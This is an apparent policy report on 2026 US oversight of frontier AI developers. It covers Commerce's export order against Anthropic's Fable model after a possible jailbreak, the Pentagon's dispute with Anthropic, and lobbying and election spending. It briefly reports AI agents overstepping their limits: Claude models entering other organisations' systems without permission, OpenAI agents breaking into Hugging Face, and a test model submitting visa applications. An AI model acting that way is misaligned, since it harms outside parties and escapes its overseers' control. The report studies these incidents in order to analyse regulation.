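1. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country.
2. This applies only if someone "releases" the technology or its source code to that person.
3. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights or source code.
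4. An ordinary user has therefore probably not received an export, although an employee who works with the weights might have.

Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal a great deal about it. A foreign developer can ask it a huge number of questions and train a competing model on the answers, a method called distillation, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Under the rules, giving a foreign national in the United States a program's machine-readable code doesn't count as an export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

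Commerce also weakened its case by advising companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely through the cloud was not an export. Mayer Brown notes that this advice was still on the department's website. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked that power. The military intelligence rule names particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered foreigners from every country. These arguments make the order look legally weak, at least as applied to ordinary customers. The customer that sued, which has employees in Canada, argues that the order exceeded the department's authority, but a court may have little left to decide because the government backed down after 18 days.

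Export law is also a poor tool for making a model safe. It let Commerce restrict foreign users but not Americans, regardless of how they meant to use the model. Fable went offline for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't identify its users' nationalities. A company that could might have obeyed the same order while leaving the model available to hundreds of millions of Americans, including any who wanted to use it for hacking.

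Anthropic held that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The government could reasonably want to act faster than such a process might allow. If someone really had found an easy way to make the model write attack code, a few weeks of hearings could have given criminals and foreign spies plenty of time to use it. A law could address both concerns by allowing an emergency order that expires quickly unless officials publish evidence for it.

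Congress responded after Commerce had acted. On 18 June Representative Liccardo asked in his *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) what the new use of export powers meant for other AI developers. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to. The hearing produced useful information, from an official rather than a company, but it didn't affect the order, which Commerce had already lifted.

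### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government is also a large customer, and it tried to use that position against Anthropic. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply chain risk. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the government had publicly applied the label to a US company.

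Officials generally reserve the label for companies with links to foreign adversaries. The laws behind it let the government exclude a supplier from sensitive contracts if an adversary could use the supplier's products to spy on or sabotage American systems. Anthropic's refusal to permit two uses doesn't obviously pose that kind of risk.

Anthropic sued in two courts. In the narrower case, a federal appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the designation while it considered the matter. In the other, a federal judge in California paused the designation with a preliminary injunction. Neither ruling settled whether the designation was lawful, and the California case was still under way in July.

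The dispute is a poor model for safety oversight because the government used its buying power to make a developer relax its restrictions. A department could instead refuse to buy any model whose developer had not passed an independent audit, and it could do this without a new law covering the whole industry. But a company can give up the contract, and even a strict rule wouldn't directly stop it from selling the same model to other customers.

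### Which companies drew attention, and why

| Company | Signed the accord? | Main official action in 2026 | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Hawley's inquiry, the Australian hearing and California's lawsuit | Its agents' access to outside systems |
| | | The FTC's investigation | Unclear |
| | | Government request to limit GPT-5.6 | Review before release |
| Anthropic | Yes | Commerce's order | A possible jailbreak |
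| | | The Pentagon's designation | A dispute over how the military could use Claude |
| | | The Force's first case | A test model's visa applications |
| | | The FTC's investigation | Unclear |
| Google, Meta, xAI | Yes | Possibly the FTC's investigation | Unclear |
| Microsoft | No | Possibly the FTC's investigation | Unclear |

Most of these actions followed an incident or a dispute. The clearest exception is the examination of GPT-5.6, which officials carried out as a matter of routine, though OpenAI could have refused. The FTC's investigation may be another exception, since it covers several companies and apparently began before the summer's best-known breach became public.

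Officials pursued OpenAI and Anthropic most, but that does not show they are the most dangerous developers, because both also disclosed a good deal about their own failures. Infosecurity Magazine counts four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission. It notes that Meta has reported a testing incident too.

If disclosing an incident brings an investigation, companies have a reason to say less, but Michael's reporting system depends on them saying more. Aviation regulators have dealt with a similar problem by promising lenient treatment to pilots who promptly report their own mistakes. In its October warning, the Force threatened companies that report late but offered nothing to those that report early.

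Regular inspections would avoid much of this problem, because officials would visit every developer whether or not it had reported anything. Clayton has pointed to finance as an example, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. Those agencies had a strong negotiating position because Congress had already given them the power to examine banks and brokers. Clayton's group has no such power over AI developers, and its charter expires in February.

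## How do the companies try to influence elected officials?

Frontier AI companies lobby officials, and some of their executives and investors also pay to elect sympathetic ones. A political group backed by Anthropic wants stricter rules for AI developers, while a rival group backed by OpenAI's president and investors wants lighter ones. Together, the two groups spent more than $110 million on the 2026 US elections.

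### What the companies spend on lobbying

Companies must report their spending on federal lobbying every quarter. The table gives the reported amounts in millions of dollars.

| Company | 2025 | Jan–Mar 2026 | Apr–Jun 2026 | Jul–Sep 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26.3 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Alphabet | 16.6 | 4.1 | 3.6 (Google only) | Google usually reports over 3 |
| Microsoft | 10.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 | At least 2 |
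| Anthropic | About 3.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Most of the 2025 lobbying totals come from *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories During First Year*, an analysis of the disclosures by the campaign group Issue One. Anthropic's total comes from Quartz (2026). For 2026, the first-quarter figures come mainly from Fortune (2026) and Tech Oversight, and the second-quarter figures from Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The third-quarter figures come mainly from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) and UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US*. xAI's sister company X reported $720,000 for 2025, not counting any lobbying by SpaceX.

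Meta's total includes lobbying on subjects other than AI. The largest technology companies also lobby on content moderation, digital taxes, trade and privacy, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Companies list the subjects they lobbied on but don't have to report how much they spent on each. If Meta spent a quarter of its 2025 total on AI, it spent about $6.6 million, roughly twice OpenAI's lobbying spending on all subjects. If it spent a tenth, the two amounts would be about equal.

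Nearly all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying concerns AI in some way, but much of it has little to do with safety. Between July and September, Anthropic lobbied on subjects including children's online safety, export controls and who pays for data centres' electricity. OpenAI lobbied on subjects including copyright and on cybersecurity tests for frontier models.

The federal figures also generally exclude lobbying of foreign governments and of state governments, which passed the main American laws on frontier AI. Trade associations report their spending separately, and companies can pay for research, advertising and events that shape legislators' views without counting as lobbying. According to Infobae, Nvidia uses a definition of lobbying from tax law, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic use the one in the lobbying law, so their totals aren't strictly comparable.

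Lobbying is also very cheap for these companies. Anthropic's record quarter cost it about as much as it earned in revenue every 16 minutes.

### Whose money went into the elections

The most powerful tool for election spending is the super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An ordinary corporate PAC may donate to candidates, but its money comes from employees. Anthropic formed a corporate PAC in April 2026, funded by voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 per person a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Alphabet and Microsoft also have corporate PACs.

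Leading the Future, the largest super PAC network focused on AI, launched in August 2025. It wants a single set of light national rules to override state laws. Its biggest donors include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. Marc Andreessen, one of the founders, also sits on Meta's board. OpenAI says it is independent of the network, but its global policy chief helped conceive the network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

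Public First, the rival network, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, the nonprofit at its centre. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) stated that neither donation could be used to influence the election of any candidate. Even with this restriction, the donations can indirectly support campaigns, because when Anthropic pays for the nonprofit's educational work, the nonprofit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns. It doesn't have to name those donors, and some remain anonymous.

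| Source | Whose money? | Amount | Where it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The company's | $40 million | Public First Action, not for use in elections |
| Dario Amodei | His own | $1 million | Public First |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | $25 million | Leading the Future |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Their own | $25 million | Trump's political committee |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Their own | $25 million each | Leading the Future |
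| Meta | The company's | $65 million planned | Its own super PACs for state elections |
| Elon Musk | His own | Over $445 million | Mainly Republican campaigns |

*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of federal election records, gives the figure for Amodei. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives the amounts for Andreessen and Horowitz, also from official filings. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports the Brockmans' gift to Trump's committee.

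Meta is the clearest case of a developer spending its own money to influence elections. It planned to put $20 million into a Californian super PAC and $45 million into one for other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that part of the aim was to counter state regulation of AI.

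Musk spent far more than anyone else, but his donations are weak evidence of xAI's policy because he has other businesses and strong political opinions on many subjects. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future are easier to connect with AI because the group exists to influence AI policy. Even so, a personal donation doesn't commit OpenAI to the donor's views, and many of its employees objected to Brockman's.

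### What the money achieved

The clearest fight over AI policy was the June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, came second. The two networks spent $21.3 million on his candidacy, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent over $8 million of that against him, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

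The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated a prominent opponent without gaining an ally. It may still have frightened other legislators, who could conclude that writing an AI law would bring millions of dollars in attack ads. But Brockman abandoned plans to give another $25 million after OpenAI's staff objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

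In November, Public First helped elect two candidates to Congress who had written state AI laws: Scott Wiener of California, who wrote SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Leading the Future's largest spending in a competitive general election was in South Carolina's Senate race, where its Republican arm and a linked committee spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham. NDTV Profit puts the figure at just over $4.1 million. Graham lost to her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline."

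None of these November results isolates the effect of AI. Democrats did well across the country, and anger about data centres was as much about electricity bills and jobs as about dangerous models. The networks' overall records are even less informative. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but many of them had safe seats. Public First won 10 of 17 races. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general elections by late October.

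Winning candidates don't always adopt their backers' views, either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Spending on a candidate who is likely to win may help secure a meeting later, but the public is unlikely to find out what the meeting achieved.

Public First, which supports AI regulation, reported spending over $63 million on elections, more than the about $54 million that Leading the Future spent. This contradicts the claim by Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action, quoted in POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

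### Where the companies stand on AI laws

The main dispute is over federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House proposed that Congress override them. Leading the Future's nonprofit arm urged Congress to adopt that proposal, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered With AI Industry’s*.

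| Company | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Endorsed it in September 2025, before it passed | Criticised an early version in June 2025; supported the law that December | Opposes it unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards |
| OpenAI | Sought an exemption for companies that follow EU or federal rules; later welcomed the law | Supported the law in December 2025 | Wants regulation only at the federal level |
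| Meta | Called the law a positive step after it passed | No known position | Funds committees that oppose state AI rules |
| Google | No known position | No known position | Asked for it in March 2025 |
| Microsoft | No known position | No known position | Its lobbyists reportedly backed a ten-year ban on state AI rules in 2025 |
| xAI | No known position | No known position | No known position |

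None of the six companies appears to have taken a public position on SB 813, a California bill that would have private bodies certify AI systems. Musk supported SB 1047, a stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024.

OpenAI has changed its position on regulation more than once. In May 2023, Sam Altman told senators that the government should license the most powerful models. In March 2025, OpenAI proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state rules. In May 2025, Altman told the Senate that requiring official approval before a model's release would be "disastrous". On 9 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules.

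The latest change came less than two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI may have learned from the breach that voluntary measures weren't enough. It may also have expected new laws and wanted to influence them. Mandatory national rules are compatible with OpenAI's long-standing wish to avoid state regulation, because Congress could pass a modest federal law that overrides stricter state laws. The details of any bill OpenAI supports will therefore be better evidence of its aims than its call for regulation.

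Anthropic has moved towards supporting stricter rules. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) asked mainly for transparency and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. By July it considered transparency alone "insufficient" and wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

That power could seriously harm Anthropic, which is some evidence that the company is sincere. But it has commercial reasons for other parts of its programme. For example, it supports tighter controls on AI chip exports, which may protect national security and would also slow its Chinese competitors.

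### Former officials on boards and trusts

People also move between government and the bodies that oversee AI companies.

| Company | Person | Government role | Role at the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chris Liddell | Deputy White House chief of staff until 2021 | Director by April 2026; safety and risk committee |
| Anthropic | Ben Bernanke | Chair of the Federal Reserve until 2014 | Trustee |
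| Anthropic | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | California Supreme Court justice until 2021 | Appointed a trustee in January 2026 |
| OpenAI | Paul Nakasone | Head of the National Security Agency until February 2024 | Director since June 2024; safety committee |
| OpenAI | Larry Summers | Treasury secretary until 2001 | Director from 2023 to 2025 |
| Meta | Dina Powell McCormick | Deputy national security adviser until 2018 | Director in 2025, then president |
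| Microsoft | Penny Pritzker | Commerce secretary until 2017 | Joined the board in 2017 |

Former officials bring useful knowledge. Nakasone ran the agency responsible for much of America's electronic spying and cyber defence, so he can judge, as few AI researchers could, whether OpenAI's models would help a hostile state and whether such a state could steal them. Governments can benefit from the exchange too, because without people who understand frontier models they have to rely on what developers tell them. Paul Christiano, who advises a federal testing agency while serving on OpenAI's safety committee, illustrates both benefits and the conflict of interest they create.

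The main worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. An official who hopes to join a company's board may avoid antagonising it while in office. After the official leaves government, former colleagues may give that person better access than others get. Federal law limits this by barring many senior officials from lobbying their old agencies, usually for a year or two, but it generally lets them advise a company without contacting the agency themselves.

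These concerns don't apply equally to everyone in the table. Bernanke left office more than eight years before ChatGPT existed, so he can hardly have done Anthropic favours as an official. Nakasone joined OpenAI about four months after leaving a post to which its technology was directly relevant. Cuéllar co-led the expert group whose June 2025 report helped shape SB 53, and Anthropic announced him as a trustee seven months later. There is no sign that he shaped the report to please Anthropic, and the trust doesn't pay him to lobby for it, but he now helps oversee a company that must obey SB 53.

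Having a former official on the board doesn't guarantee favourable treatment. Liddell had worked for Trump, yet Trump's Commerce Department issued the order that took Anthropic's models offline in June 2026.

Moves from the industry into government may matter more than moves the other way, because they give people from the industry official power. Scott Kupor, one of the leaders of Trump's Super Intelligence Force, was previously a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz. Trump put the investor David Sacks in charge of organising the legal challenge to state AI laws. Sacks and his firm controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies, according to Issue One.

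### Informing legislators or bending the rules

Legislators need information from developers, who know the most about how they train and test their models. But outsiders can't always tell whether a developer is accurately warning about a badly written clause or trying to weaken it out of self-interest.

OpenAI has asked for antitrust protection. Competition law might discourage developers from telling one another about a dangerous flaw, so an exemption for safety information could prevent accidents. A broader exemption could let them coordinate on prices or product launches. OpenAI's lobbying disclosures give only the subject, so outsiders would need to read the wording it proposed to tell which exemption it wants. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that a subject listed in a filing doesn't show whether the company supports a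 particular provision, and that the amount spent doesn't show that the lobbying changed a decision.

The best evidence would be the companies' private proposals, compared with their public statements and successive drafts of the law. Such evidence occasionally becomes public. In 2023 TIME obtained a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before, in which the company argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman was by then publicly calling for AI regulation. OpenAI said officials had requested the paper. TIME got it through freedom of information rules, but the equivalent American law doesn't apply to Congress.

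In June 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark complained that the RAISE Act could impose multimillion-dollar fines for minor breaches and might hurt smaller companies. The final law cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and spared companies below a revenue threshold its heaviest duties. Both changes fit his complaints, but many others had lobbied on the bill, and the threshold didn't exempt Anthropic. Without the private correspondence, outsiders can't tell whose arguments persuaded the governor or whether the original fines would have caused harm.

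Lobbying to prevent a law leaves even less evidence, because if it succeeds, there is no final text to compare with what the company asked for. Members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress by October 2026, according to POGO, and most federal bills die without a vote. A company that wants no law may only need to persuade a committee's chair not to schedule a vote on a bill, or 41 of the 100 senators to block it.
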